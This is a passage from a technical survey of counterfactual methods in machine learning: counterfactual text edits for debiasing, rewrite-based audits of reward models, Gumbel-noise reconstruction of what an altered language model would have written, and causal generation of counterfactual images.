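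Some pairs, such as "That's so gay" and "That's so straight", should not get the same prediction, because on many forums only the first is an insult. Garg and colleagues call such pairs asymmetric and tried to avoid them by applying the penalty to non-toxic comments only. This didn't work, because the classifier learned nearly identical vectors for all identity terms and carried these over to toxic comments. With λ = 5, logit pairing missed 83 toxic comments that the ordinary classifier had caught, and caught 20 that the ordinary classifier had missed. One of the researchers judged 27 of the 83 to be asymmetric, and none of the 20.

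*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) deals with asymmetry by first labelling about 2,500 pairs of prompts according to whether the demographic information changes what a correct response requires. A medical question, for example, may need different answers for a man and a woman. For symmetric pairs, where the information should not matter, the method equalizes the expected rewards for the two prompts during reinforcement learning. The paper reports that this makes responses more consistent without lowering their quality, whereas standard training to follow instructions perpetuates the bias. People still have to decide which pairs are symmetric, and for this the paper uses a labelling policy developed with domain experts.

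### Edits by people

Attributes such as the sentiment of a review don't correspond to a short list of words. For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) therefore paid people to edit film reviews. Each editor had to reverse the sentiment, keep the text coherent and make no unnecessary changes. Each edited review gets the opposite label, which breaks accidental associations between words and labels. For example, if unfavourable reviews often contain the word "horror", an editor who makes one favourable will usually leave the word in. The word then occurs about equally often under both labels, so a classifier can no longer rely on it.

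The table shows percent accuracy on original and edited reviews for a Bi-LSTM, which is a small recurrent network, and for BERT, a larger network pretrained on a lot of other text.

| Training reviews | Bi-LSTM: original | Bi-LSTM: edited | BERT: original | BERT: edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 79.3 | 55.7 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| 1,700 edited | 62.5 | 89.1 | 80.4 | 90.8 |
| 1,700 of each | 81.5 | 92.0 | 88.5 | 95.1 |
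| 3,400 original | 80.4 | 59.6 | 90.2 | 86.1 |
| 19,000 original | 86.3 | 68.0 | 93.2 | 88.3 |

The large gains on edited reviews are weak evidence, because a classifier may learn the editors' habits. BERT could tell edited reviews from original ones 77% of the time. *Detecting Local Insights from Global Labels* (2019) argues that for a task like this, which has plenty of natural data, a test on another real domain is generally more informative than a test on edited texts. Kaushik and colleagues also tested on other domains. Training on the mixed set instead of the same number of original reviews raised BERT's accuracy from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon reviews, from 79.3% to 82.9% on Twitter posts and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp reviews. Across five kinds of classifier, the mixed set did better in 14 of 15 comparisons. These gains are real, but the training sets were matched by size, not cost.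 Each edit cost 65 cents, while film reviews that come with a rating are nearly free.

Two people who follow the same instructions rarely make the same edit. Kaushik and colleagues gave each review to two editors and measured how much the locations of their edits overlapped. The overlap was 42% for the shortest reviews, 16% for the longest and 26% overall. More than one text can therefore satisfy the instruction to change only the sentiment, and a classifier's response to a counterfactual review depends partly on which editor wrote it.

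Automatic editors had more trouble with the task. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) gives an example in which an earlier program edited a favourable review of the film *Crash*. The review said the film tried to show how racism was bad, and the program changed "bad" to "best". This reverses a word but gives the reader no reason to think the reviewer disliked the film.

In *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) asked people to make narrower edits to 2,299 restaurant reviews, changing one aspect at a time (food, service, ambiance or noise). "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" might become "Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter". The result was 15,089 texts. Five other people then rated each text, and in 99% of cases the majority agreed that the edit had achieved its goal.

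The pairs show how much each aspect matters to human raters and to a classifier. These are the average changes in the overall rating, in stars, when an aspect goes from negative to positive:

| Aspect | Human raters | BERT classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

Abraham and colleagues consider the two columns well aligned, but the classifier reacts about 40% more strongly than people do to service and ambiance. They also used the pairs to test several methods that estimate such effects without seeing the edited text. Most did worse than a simple baseline that takes another real review with the desired combination of aspects and compares the classifier's outputs on the two reviews.

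Formally, CEBaB targets a third-rung quantity, the review the same diner would have written if, say, the food had been bad. The edited review is an editor's guess at that text, since the editors never met the diner. A diner served bad food might also have been less patient with the waiter, or might have complained in person and written nothing.

### Turning edited representations back into text

A word list misses subtle signs of gender, and human editors are expensive. Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues (2024), in *Intervention Lens*, edit the vector that a network computes from a text and then recover a text from the new vector. They worked with short biographies from the internet, in three steps:

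1. Encode the biography as a vector.
2. Change the vector. One method, LEACE, removes the information that a linear classifier could use to tell men from women. Another, MiMiC, moves men's vectors so that their mean and covariance match those of women's vectors, or the reverse. MiMiC+ moves them further in the same direction.
3. Use a second model to guess a text, encode the guess, compare the result with the target vector and revise the guess, repeatedly.

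Readers judged 86% of men's biographies to be about women after MiMiC, compared with 10% before, but the biographies changed in other ways too. The original biography of Barry Wax, a Florida lawyer, mentions an award for 2017 and 2018. In the MiMiC version, "Ms. Wax" receives it in 2016 and practises employment, real estate, bankruptcy and family law, none of which the original mentions. MiMiC+ adds child custody. Doctors' titles often changed from "Dr." to "Ms.". The third step alone causes some of this damage, since a profession classifier trained on texts that went through it with the vector unchanged was 5 percentage points less accurate than one trained on the originals.

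MiMiC changes more than the pronouns, so it might delete the football captaincy from a man's résumé. It would do so because women's résumés seldom contain one, not because this man would have lacked it as a woman. MiMiC matches one group's vectors to the other's with as little movement as possible. This is a choice of coupling, and the biographies contain no evidence about whether it is the right one.

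The recovered texts can still be useful for training. Avitan and colleagues trained classifiers to predict a person's profession. The gap in the table is the typical difference, across 28 professions, between the share of men and the share of women whose profession the classifier predicts correctly.

| Training data | Accuracy (%) | Gender gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Original biographies | 86.4 | 14.3 |
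| Originals without pronouns and other gender markers | 85.3 | 11.2 |
| Originals plus LEACE texts | 86.6 | 13.0 |
| Originals plus MiMiC texts | 86.1 | 12.1 |
| Originals plus MiMiC+ texts | 85.8 | 10.6 |

Avitan and colleagues write that augmentation reduces the gap more than deleting the gender markers does. Their figures support this only for MiMiC+, the method that adds the most stereotypes to the text. Deleting the markers is far simpler and gets most of the benefit, though it reduces accuracy slightly more.

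Other methods change a text's vector without producing a new text. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Empowering Language Understanding with Counterfactual Reasoning*, use human-edited pairs to learn how to split a text's vector x into a part u that is irrelevant to the label and a remainder. At test time they compute 2u − x, which reverses the remainder, and another network compares the predictions for the two vectors and gives the final answer. They report gains of 5.1% to 15.6%. Nobody can read such a "counterfactual sample" to check whether it is plausible, so it has to be judged by its effect on accuracy.

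### Rewrites by language models

Language models now make most edits of this kind, because they write fluently and can follow instructions such as "make this more negative and change nothing else". A common use is to examine reward models, which score a language model's responses during training as a substitute for human judgment. A developer may want to know whether a reward model favours long answers because of their length. Comparing the average scores of long and short answers won't show this, since long answers may also be better.

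The rewriting model also changes things it was not told to change. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) showed this in *RATE* with film reviews, using whether a review starts with a vowel as an attribute that should not affect its score. They added typos to the reviews that started with a vowel. In one example, the reward model gave such a review −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant but also corrected the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing the two scores would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points, even though the rewrite also removed the typos.

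Their correction is to rewrite twice. GPT-4o turns the new version back into one that starts with a vowel, which also has no typos and also scores −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect of 0. For a response y that has the attribute, the estimate is

R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0))

where R is the reward and Re(y, w) is a rewrite of y that sets the attribute to w. Averaged over many reviews, this estimate stayed near zero however many typos Reber and colleagues added, while the single-rewrite estimate became more and more wrong.

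Reber and colleagues prove that the method gives the correct average effect under two assumptions. The unintended changes must have the same distribution in both directions, and their effect on the reward must simply add to that of everything else. The first assumption fails if, for example, the rewriter adds exclamation marks when it makes a text positive but not when it makes one negative. The marks then appear in only one of the two rewrites, so their effect doesn't cancel. Some attributes are also hard to isolate even in principle. A longer answer has to contain something that the shorter one doesn't, so the instruction to the rewriter determines whether "length" means padding, examples or extra detail. They accept that judging the quality of a rewrite is ultimately subjective.

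For several leading reward models of the time, the method gave much smaller estimates of the effect of length than a plain comparison of averages did. Reber and colleagues conclude that the well-known "length bias" of reward models may be mainly an artifact of how people had measured it. One model designed to be less biased towards length had improved less than the plain comparison suggested, and may have started to penalize complexity.

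Later work uses rewrites to correct biases as well as diagnose them. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) has GPT-4o write both the first and the second rewrites, then fine-tunes reward models on edited examples. To correct a preference for jargon, for example, it uses 750 edited examples and 250 ordinary ones. *RewardExplainer* (2026) first checks whether an attribute applies to a response and finds the passage that shows it, so that the rewriter can make a smaller edit. Two language models then grade each edit from 1 to 10 on how well it makes the intended change and preserves the rest of the response. One of them also wrote the edits, so it may miss its own mistakes.

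Even a perfect edit can lead to a wrong conclusion, because language models often react to changes that don't affect the meaning. *Compared to What?* (2026) criticizes benchmarks that treat every difference within a pair as an effect of the demographic attribute, and uses harmless paraphrases as a baseline. If changing a patient's sex in a prompt alters 12% of a model's recommendations, but rewording the prompt alters 11%, the swap shows little beyond general instability. If the model samples its words at random, some answers will differ even when the prompt is identical. The direction of the changes also matters. If paraphrases move recommendations up and down equally often, but changing male to female nearly always moves them down, the swap has found a bias even though the two percentages are almost the same.

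## Reconstructing what an altered language model would have written

Language models usually choose each word at random, weighted by probability, so two runs on the same prompt can differ even when the model hasn't changed. A developer who wants to see how debiasing a model changed one particular sentence therefore can't just sample from the debiased model, because some of the difference would come from new random numbers. The counterfactual is the sentence the debiased model would have produced from the same random numbers as the original.

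*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete et al., 2024) gives a method for reconstructing what an altered model would have written. It covers three ways of altering a model. Steering shifts the network's internal vectors while it runs, editing changes a small set of weights to replace a fact, and fine-tuning trains the model further. Each replaces part of the equation that produces the text, so each is an intervention, and ordinary sampling from the altered model gives an interventional distribution. Generating a counterfactual, the third rung of Pearl's causal hierarchy, also requires specifying how randomness enters the sampling.

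### Inferring and replaying the noise

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At position t it gives every token v in its vocabulary a score ℓ_t(v), called a logit, and chooses v with a probability proportional to the exponential of that score. The Gumbel-max trick, a known result in statistics, produces the same probabilities by adding independent noise to each logit and taking the largest total:

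w_t = argmax_v [ℓ_t(v) + U_t(v)]

Each U_t(v) comes from a Gumbel distribution, which one can sample by computing −log(−log r) for a random number r between 0 and 1. These noise values are the background factors. Once they are fixed, the prompt and the model's weights determine the whole text.

Usually nobody has kept the noise behind an existing sentence, so Ravfogel and colleagues infer it, which they call hindsight Gumbel sampling. The full algorithm is:

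1. Run the base model on the observed sentence and note the logits at each position.
2. At each position, draw a winning total from a Gumbel distribution shifted by log Σ_v exp(ℓ_t(v)), and assign it to the observed token. The largest total has this distribution whichever token wins.
3. For every other token, draw a total from a Gumbel distribution shifted by that token's logit and cut off at the winning total.
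4. Subtract the logits from the totals. The remainders are noise values that would have made the base model write exactly this sentence.
5. Give the altered model the same prompt. At each position, add the stored noise to the altered model's logits, take the token with the largest total and append it to the text.
6. If the new text runs longer than the old one, draw fresh noise for the extra positions.

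In Pearl's terms, steps 1 to 4 are abduction, the switch to the altered model is the action, and the rest is prediction. Many noise values could have produced the same sentence, so repeating the procedure can give different counterfactual sentences. If the alteration changes no logits, the procedure always reproduces the original sentence, up to the point where that sentence ended.

### One token worked through

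Suppose a base model continues a sentence about a doctor with "he" (probability 0.6), "she" (0.3) or "they" (0.1). A debiased version gives these words probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. The base model wrote "he", and we want to know what the debiased model would have written.

We can use the logarithms of the base model's probabilities as logits, which gives −0.51 for "he", −1.20 for "she" and −2.30 for "they". Suppose steps 2 and 3 produce totals of 0.80 for "he", 0.10 for "she" and −1.50 for "they". Debiasing lowers the logit of "he" by 0.69, raises that of "she" by 0.69 and leaves that of "they" unchanged, so the new totals are 0.11, 0.79 and −1.50, and the word becomes "she". If the original total for "she" had been −0.90, its new total would have been −0.21 and the word would have stayed "he". In general, "she" overtakes "he" if its original total was less than 1.39 below that of "he".

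To get probabilities, we have to average over all such draws. Lorberbom, Maddison and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms*, prove a formula for the chance that a token wins in both models. It takes each rival's probability relative to that token, in whichever model the rival is relatively stronger. "She" is 0.5 times as likely as "he" in the base model and 2 times as likely in the debiased one, and for "they" the figures are 1/6 and 1/3. So

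P("he" in both) = 1 / (1 + 2 + 1/3) = 0.30

Both models write "he" with probability 0.30. Dividing by 0.6, the probability of the observed "he", gives a 0.50 chance that the debiased model would also have written "he". For "they", the same formula gives a joint probability of 1/(1 + 6 + 6), or 0.077. The debiased model writes "they" with probability 0.1, and the remaining 0.023 must come from cases where the base model wrote "he", because the logit of "she" rose more than any other and a "she" therefore never changes to "they". Dividing 0.023 by 0.6 gives 0.04 for "they", which leaves 0.46 for "she".

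Another standard way to sample is the inverse-CDF method. It lays the tokens end to end on a line from 0 to 1, each with a length equal to its probability, and picks the token on which a single random number falls. With the order he, they, she, the segments are:

| Model | he | they | she |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0 to 0.6 | 0.6 to 0.7 | 0.7 to 1 |
| Debiased | 0 to 0.3 | 0.3 to 0.4 | 0.4 to 1 |

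Since the base model wrote "he", the random number was between 0 and 0.6. Reusing it in the debiased model gives "he" with probability 0.3/0.6 = 0.50, "they" with 0.1/0.6 = 0.17 and "she" with 0.2/0.6 = 0.33.

| Debiased model's word after an observed "he" | Fresh sampling | Replayed Gumbel noise | Replayed inverse-CDF |
|---|---|---|---|
| he | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| she | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| they | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.17 |

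All three columns are consistent with the same two models. With Gumbel noise, for instance, an observed "she" always stays "she" and an observed "they" becomes "she" 23% of the time, so the debiased model's share of "she" is 0.6 × 0.46 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.23 = 0.60. With the inverse-CDF method, an observed "they" always becomes "she", and the share is again 0.6 × 0.33 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.60. Sampling more text separately from the two models cannot favour one column over another, because experiments do not determine the coupling.

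A developer who wants to know how often the debiased model will write "he" needs the 0.30 from fresh sampling. The 0.50 applies to sentences where the base model wrote "he".

### Side effects on paired sentences

Ravfogel and colleagues used replayed noise to test whether common alterations affect only what they are meant to affect. They worked with GPT2-XL and LLaMA3-8b, two open models that are far weaker than current ones, and applied three kinds of alteration:

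- MEMIT, an editing method, moved the Louvre from Paris to Rome or the habitat of koalas from Australia to New Zealand.
- Steering made a model more truthful, or used MiMiC to shift its internal vectors for men's biographies towards those for women's.
- Instruction tuning, a form of fine-tuning, trained a model on demonstrations of following instructions.

For each pair of base and altered models, the experiment used the first five words of 500 Wikipedia sentences as prompts. The base model continued each prompt for up to 25 tokens, and the experiment then reconstructed what the altered model would have written. Few of the sentences concern the Louvre, koalas or gender, so an alteration that affects only its target should leave nearly all the continuations unchanged. The measure of change was the normalized edit distance, which is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed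 to turn one text into the other, relative to length.

MEMIT was the most precise technique, with edit distances of 10 to 15%. Steering and instruction tuning changed the sentences more. For the five randomly chosen prompts shown in the paper, each of the two MEMIT edits left four continuations unchanged, while the other techniques changed all five. Some of the changes are unrelated to the goal. The koala edit changed the range of an insect species from Mexico and Central America to Switzerland and Italy, and gender steering turned an event celebrating John Lennon's music into a call for orchestra auditions.

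These distances need careful interpretation because a changed token becomes part of the context for every later token, so one small early difference can lead to an entirely different sentence. The noise is also tied to token positions, so an extra word misaligns it for all the later tokens. Edit distance also counts harmless rewording as well as changed facts.

The size of the distance also depends on the coupling. In the one-token example, the word changes in 32% of cases with Gumbel noise, 40% with the inverse-CDF order above, 30% with the order he, she, they, and 63% with fresh sampling. The minimum for these two distributions is 30%, but Lorberbom and colleagues prove that no single mechanism can reach the minimum for every pair of distributions over three outcomes. The 10 to 15% is therefore a third-rung quantity, and another sampler could give a different figure for the same edit.

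A second experiment tested sentences that the edit was supposed to change. The base model wrote texts about the Louvre, and the experiment used the 75 that mentioned both the museum and Paris. In 54.6% of the counterfactuals the Louvre was in Rome, and the other 45.4% still mentioned Paris. When the edit worked, it often changed other details besides the city. For example, a sentence about Bernard le Gendre founding the museum in Paris in 1308 became one about Pope Hadrian founding it in Rome in 1108.

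The edited model's 54.6% rate of putting the Louvre in Rome applies only to texts in which the base model had mentioned Paris. Fresh sampling would probably show a higher rate. Because all 75 texts mentioned Paris, the inferred noise favours "Paris", just as it favoured "he" in the one-token example. Three of the thirteen prompts also contain the word "Paris", such as "Paris is home to museums such as", and the edited model cannot remove it.

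### What this implies for surgical debiasing

Gender steering is the alteration closest to debiasing, and its side effects changed details a developer would want to preserve. In one pair of biographies, an assistant professor of education became an assistant professor of microbiology and immunology. In another, the base model wrote "she" and the steered model wrote "he", the opposite of the intended change.

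Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, repeated the gender steering on GPT2-XL with 250 biographies, giving the model the first eight tokens of each. With replayed token noise, the person's most probable profession changed in 40% of cases. They attribute this to replaying the noise, which preserves tokens rather than meanings. In their example, an agent in a text game meets a bear and cautiously picks option 2, to hide. Replaying the token noise in another scene also makes option 2 more likely, even though option 2 there is to face a lion.

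Their alternative carries over the meaning. It classifies the observed text, for example by profession, and infers the background factors behind that classification. It then works out how the altered model's text would be classified given the same factors, and reweights samples from the altered model to match. This reduced how often the profession changed from 40% to 4%, while the share of female pronouns stayed about the same.

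The method is designed to keep the profession the same, so the 4% does not show that the steering is harmless. The method suits someone who wants to rewrite a biography so that the same professional is a woman, perhaps for training data, but it would be a poor way to test whether steering changes professions.

The 40% is also hard to interpret by itself. If steering changes as many biographies from teacher to nurse as from nurse to teacher, many individual biographies change, but the model writes about each profession as often as before. Sampling many texts from each model would show this, and is usually enough to decide whether to release the steered model. Paired sentences are more useful for finding what kinds of change to look for.

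Several recent studies measure average side effects, and they also give little support to surgical debiasing. *SteeringSafety* (2025) reports that steering against bias had little effect on bias but changed how often two models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-7B, hallucinated. With one form of steering, reducing implicit bias could make explicit bias worse. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) steers one behaviour at increasing strengths, has a judge score every other behaviour, and fits a line to each set of scores. The slopes form a matrix that shows how each kind of steering affects the other behaviours. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) compares steering methods with asking for the desired behaviour in the prompt. No steering method offered a better trade-off between effect and side effects than the prompt on either of the two models tested, and stronger steering generally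 increased both. A developer should therefore try a prompt first, and test steering on tasks unrelated to bias before relying on it.

### The case for Gumbel noise

Ravfogel and colleagues accept that other mechanisms would fit the same model and give different counterfactuals. They defend theirs partly with a theory of choice that the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927. In this theory, each option has a fixed value, independent noise from one common distribution is added to every value, and the option with the largest total wins. If there are more than two options and the choice probabilities have the form that language models use, the noise has to be Gumbel. This uniqueness result depends on assuming Thurstone's form. The inverse-CDF method doesn't have that form and is an equally valid way to program a sampler.

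They also appeal to counterfactual stability, a property that *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) introduced for questions about medical treatment policies. It allows an observed outcome to change into another only if the intervention multiplied the other's probability by a larger factor than its own. The inverse-CDF method can violate this. In the paper's example, outcome 2 was observed, and an intervention changes the probabilities of four outcomes from 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. With the outcomes in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, the counterfactual is outcome 3, even though its probability fell while that of outcome 2 stayed the same. Swapping the last two outcomes in the order makes the counterfactual outcome 4. For a language model, the answer would depend on how the vocabulary is numbered, which is a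 good reason to avoid this mechanism when the real one is unknown.

However, Gumbel noise is not the only mechanism that satisfies stability. In the one-token example, stability fixes the probability of "he" at 0.50 but allows anything from 0.33 to 0.50 for "she". The inverse-CDF mechanism gives 0.33, so stability doesn't exclude it in this case, though stability is supposed to be a reason to reject it. *Counterfactual Analysis in Dynamic Latent State Models* (2022) adds that stability sometimes permits outcomes it seems designed to exclude, such as a patient doing worse under a treatment that experts know cannot harm anyone. The paper recommends searching over all the mechanisms that fit.

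Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, do this for sequential decisions and object to Gumbel noise on other grounds. Suppose three outcomes have probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, the second one occurs, and an intervention would change the probabilities to 0.4, 0 and 0.6. Gumbel noise gives the third outcome a counterfactual probability of 0.65, which is higher than 0.6 even though that outcome was possible the first time and did not occur. Under the rule they propose, counterfactual monotonicity, an outcome that occurred cannot become less likely than it would be under fresh sampling after the intervention, and one that could have occurred but didn't cannot become more likely.

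Here is how these assumptions narrow the answer for the debiased model after an observed "he":

| Assumption | he | she | they |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 0.50 | 0.33 to 1 | 0 to 0.17 |
| Stability | 0.50 | 0.33 to 0.50 | 0 to 0.17 |
| Stability and monotonicity | 0.50 | 0.40 to 0.50 | 0 to 0.10 |
| Gumbel noise | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.04 |

Lorberbom and colleagues would choose the mechanism by a stated criterion, such as the lowest variance when estimating an average effect. This is reasonable if the average is what matters, because every mechanism gives the same average and some need less data to estimate it. But low variance is no reason to believe what a mechanism implies about a single sentence. Gumbel noise is a sensible default for exploring what an alteration does, but a claim about one sentence should come with a range or a second mechanism for comparison.

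### Recording the randomness instead

A developer who controls the software can avoid this dispute by recording the sampler's random numbers and rerunning it with the altered model, without assuming a mechanism. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, point out that the default sampler in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, already implements the Gumbel-max method. For text from that sampler, replaying the recorded Gumbel noise produces what the program would in fact have written with the altered model. Someone who has only the finished text, or who uses a company's model without access to the sampler, still has to infer the noise and assume a mechanism.

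Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, developed such a system independently of Ravfogel and colleagues. They change a word in the prompt or in the model's output instead of changing the model. They save the state of the random number generator at every position, because the edited input contains a different number of tokens and restarting from the same seed would assign the random numbers to the wrong positions. Saving these states takes far less memory than saving a noise value for each token in the vocabulary.

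In tests on Llama 3 8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct, replaying the Gumbel noise after changing one token gave text closer to the original than fresh sampling did. An inverse-CDF sampler also did better than fresh sampling, but by less. Even so, changing the captain's name from Lyra to Maeve in a short story left the opening intact but turned a tragic ending into a reunion with a lost love.

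Chatzi and colleagues also used the method to look for bias. They had the models generate fictional census records, changed the sex in each record, and regenerated the text that followed with the same noise. With Llama, most of the men would have had the same or a lower income if they had been women, and most of the women would have had the same or a higher income if they had been men. Comparing median incomes would not have shown this, because the medians for men and women were identical in the original records.

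These results are exact for the program, but they describe the text it writes, not real people. They also depend on the order of the fields. Occupation can be a mediator because the prompt put it between sex and income, but education can't be one because it came after income. The share of individuals whose income falls also depends on which correct sampler is used, although the average change in income would be the same with any of them.

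The same distinction matters when comparing a base model with its debiased version. Corvelo Benz and colleagues had two models answer the same questions using the same random numbers. The expected difference in accuracy is the same as with separate random numbers, but the estimate is less noisy when the two models tend to be right or wrong together. On standard benchmarks, they needed up to 75% fewer samples to reach the same conclusions. But sharing random numbers can change the win rates when a judge picks the better of two answers to each prompt, and with more than two models it can even change the ranking, no matter how many samples are used. A win rate depends on which answers are paired, so anyone who reports one should also say how the models were sampled.

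When a person wrote the text, there is no sampler noise to record. For students' essays and summaries, *Gumbel Machine* (McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues, 2026) instead infers the noise that would have made a language model write the student's text. The model is then asked for a version with a different score on some criterion, and generates it using the same noise multiplied by a factor β. A larger β keeps the new version closer to the student's own. On a set of English learners' essays, the new versions were closer to both the originals and the requested scores than those of three other methods. On a set of summaries, they matched the requested scores much better, but one other method stayed closer to the originals.

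This is a useful way to control similarity. But the paper draws the noise from a simplified distribution instead of the exact one, and any β other than 1 changes the model's probabilities. Even with exact noise and a β of 1, the result would be what a language model would have written if it had been the author. How the student would have written a better essay depends on the student, and noise inferred from a language model carries no information about that.

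## Generating counterfactual images and testing them

A photograph or a medical scan, like a student's essay, doesn't record the random factors that helped produce it. To work out what a patient's brain scan would have looked like had the patient been ten years older, we need a model of how age and all the other factors produce a scan, and we have to infer those other factors from the scan itself. Deep generative models, which are neural networks that produce realistic images, can do both. Unlike the subtraction methods in computer vision, they apply Pearl's three steps to the real-world process that produced the picture. The difficulty is that many different models fit the same pictures.

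### From image to noise and back

Pawlowski, Castro and Glocker (2020), in *Deep Structural Causal Models for Tractable Counterfactual Inference*, built structural causal models with neural networks as equations. They tried the idea on Morpho-MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which a program can adjust the thickness and brightness of the strokes. They wrote the true equations themselves and made thicker digits brighter:

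thickness = 0.5 + U_T

brightness = 64 + 191 · σ(0.5 · U_I + 2 · thickness − 5)

Here σ is the logistic function, and U_T and U_I are background factors. A third background factor is the original handwriting, with its slant and shape. Suppose a digit has thickness 1.5 and brightness 99, and we want to know how it would have looked with thickness 2.5.

1. Abduction: solving the brightness equation gives U_I = 1, so this digit is brighter than most digits of its thickness. An encoder network turns the image into a list of numbers, z, that stands for the handwriting.
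2. Action: set the thickness to 2.5.
3. Prediction: recompute the brightness with U_I = 1, which gives 183. A decoder network then draws the digit from the same z with the new thickness and brightness.

With a fresh U_I the brightness could have been quite different, for example 136 if U_I were −1.

An encoder and decoder trained together in this way form a variational autoencoder, or VAE. The list z is too short to hold every detail, so the method also carries over whatever the decoder missed:

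x* = x + μ(z, new attributes) − μ(z, old attributes)

where x is the image, x* the counterfactual and μ the decoder's prediction. If a pixel has a value of 140 and the decoder predicts 130 with the old attributes and 170 with the new ones, the counterfactual pixel is 180.

Conditional generation skips the abduction step. A conditional generator asked for "a 7 with thickness 2.5" draws new noise and produces a 7 in different handwriting. Image-editing programs start from the given picture but usually have no causal graph. *Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation* (Melistas, Spyrou and colleagues, 2024) shows the errors this can cause. An edit that changes a bearded man into a woman keeps the beard, and one that makes a bald man young leaves him bald. A causal model recomputes the beard and the baldness because it has an equation for each.

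Pawlowski and colleagues also trained a model on brain scans from the UK Biobank, a large health study. When they increased a person's age in the model, the brain in the generated scan shrank and its fluid-filled cavities grew slightly, while the individual pattern of folds stayed the same. These changes are plausible, but they point out that any such conclusion depends entirely on the assumed causal model.

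Later generators produce sharper images. A diffusion model learns to turn noise into an image by removing a little noise at a time. For the abduction step, Sanchez and Tsaftaris (2022), in *Diffusion Causal Models for Counterfactual Estimation*, run a deterministic version of this process in reverse, so that each image leads to one particular noise pattern. They then turn the noise back into an image, using a classifier at each step to shift the image towards the new attribute. The strength of this shift is adjustable, and a high setting can make the result too different from the original. Their experiments use only two variables, an image and its class. For a photograph, they describe the result as how the image should change for a classifier to assign it another class. This is closer to a counterfactual explanation than to a claim about the photographed object.

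Flow models replace the many small denoising steps with a continuous path between noise and image. They follow the path from the image back to noise with the old attributes, then forward to a new image with the new ones. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) does this with large pretrained image models. *Inversion-Free High-Dimensional Counterfactual Inference* (2026) compares this method with image-editing methods that go directly from one image to the other. Both kinds of method receive the same attributes, which the structural equations compute after a change in age.

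### Balancing data and auditing classifiers

Developers use counterfactual images to fill gaps in training data and to check whether a classifier responds to something it should ignore. These two uses require different things from the generator.

To balance a data set, a developer might turn scans of younger patients into scans of older ones until the age groups are the same size. The classifier isn't given the link between each new scan and its original, so the new scan doesn't have to show what that particular patient would have looked like. The new scans only need the right distribution and correct labels, which are both second-rung requirements. The causal graph still matters. *To do(x) or not to do(x)* (2026), which studies medical images for data augmentation, reverses the arrows in its model as a test and finds that the causal generator's results get worse.

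An audit compares a classifier's outputs on an image and an altered version of it. *Counterfactual Marginalisation* (2026) makes this comparison with a deep structural causal model to measure how robust a system is to nuisance variables. Suppose a classifier gives a woman's chest X-ray a 70% probability of showing fluid around the lungs and gives the male version 50%. Both outputs are known exactly, but if the generator also removed some of the fluid, the 20-point difference is not an effect of sex on the classifier. Even if the fluid is unchanged, the result shows how the classifier would have scored this patient as a man only if the generator correctly models how her X-ray would have differed.

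### Three generators and one man's hair

Pan and Bareinboim (2024), in *Counterfactual Image Editing*, prove that images and labels almost never determine an image counterfactual, and that adding the causal graph is not enough. In their setting, labelled attributes such as age combine with other background factors to produce the image, and the labelled attributes can be read off the image. Apart from the graph, they place no restriction on the form of the causal equations.

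In one of their examples, 40% of the old people in a set of portraits and 20% of the young people have grey hair. The graph has an arrow from age to hair colour. Someone uploads a picture of a young man without grey hair and asks how he would look if he were old. Three generators reproduce the portraits and labels perfectly:

| How the generator determines grey hair | Consistent with the graph | Chance that this man turns grey |
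|---|---|---|
| A hidden factor sets both age and hair colour, and age has no effect on hair | No | 0 |
| One random factor decides for young people and an independent one for old people | Yes | 0.40 |
| One random factor causes grey hair at any age, and a second adds to it in old age | Yes | 0.25 |

The first generator shows why the images and labels are not enough. It will never give the man grey hair, because changing his age doesn't change the hidden factor. The causal graph rules out this generator but doesn't distinguish between the other two. They differ in their coupling, which here is how a person's hair colour when young is related to their hair colour when old. In the second generator the two are independent so, oddly, a young person with grey hair would probably not have it if they were older.

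Unlabelled features cause a second problem. Suppose half of the people smile, whatever their age. In one generator, whether a person smiles stays the same when their age changes, and in another it always flips. Both generators have the same graph and produce the same distribution of portraits. This is the example of the two fair coins again, with age in place of the treatment and smiling in place of recovery. As in the causal hierarchy theorem, almost any generator has an alternative that produces the same distribution of pictures in each world but matches features differently between the two worlds.

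### What a generator can guarantee instead

Pan and Bareinboim propose a weaker standard. The user chooses a set of labelled features, and any other features may change in any way. A generator is counterfactually consistent for the chosen features if it reproduces the distribution of images and labels, and its counterfactual probabilities for those features lie within the tightest bounds that the data and graph allow.

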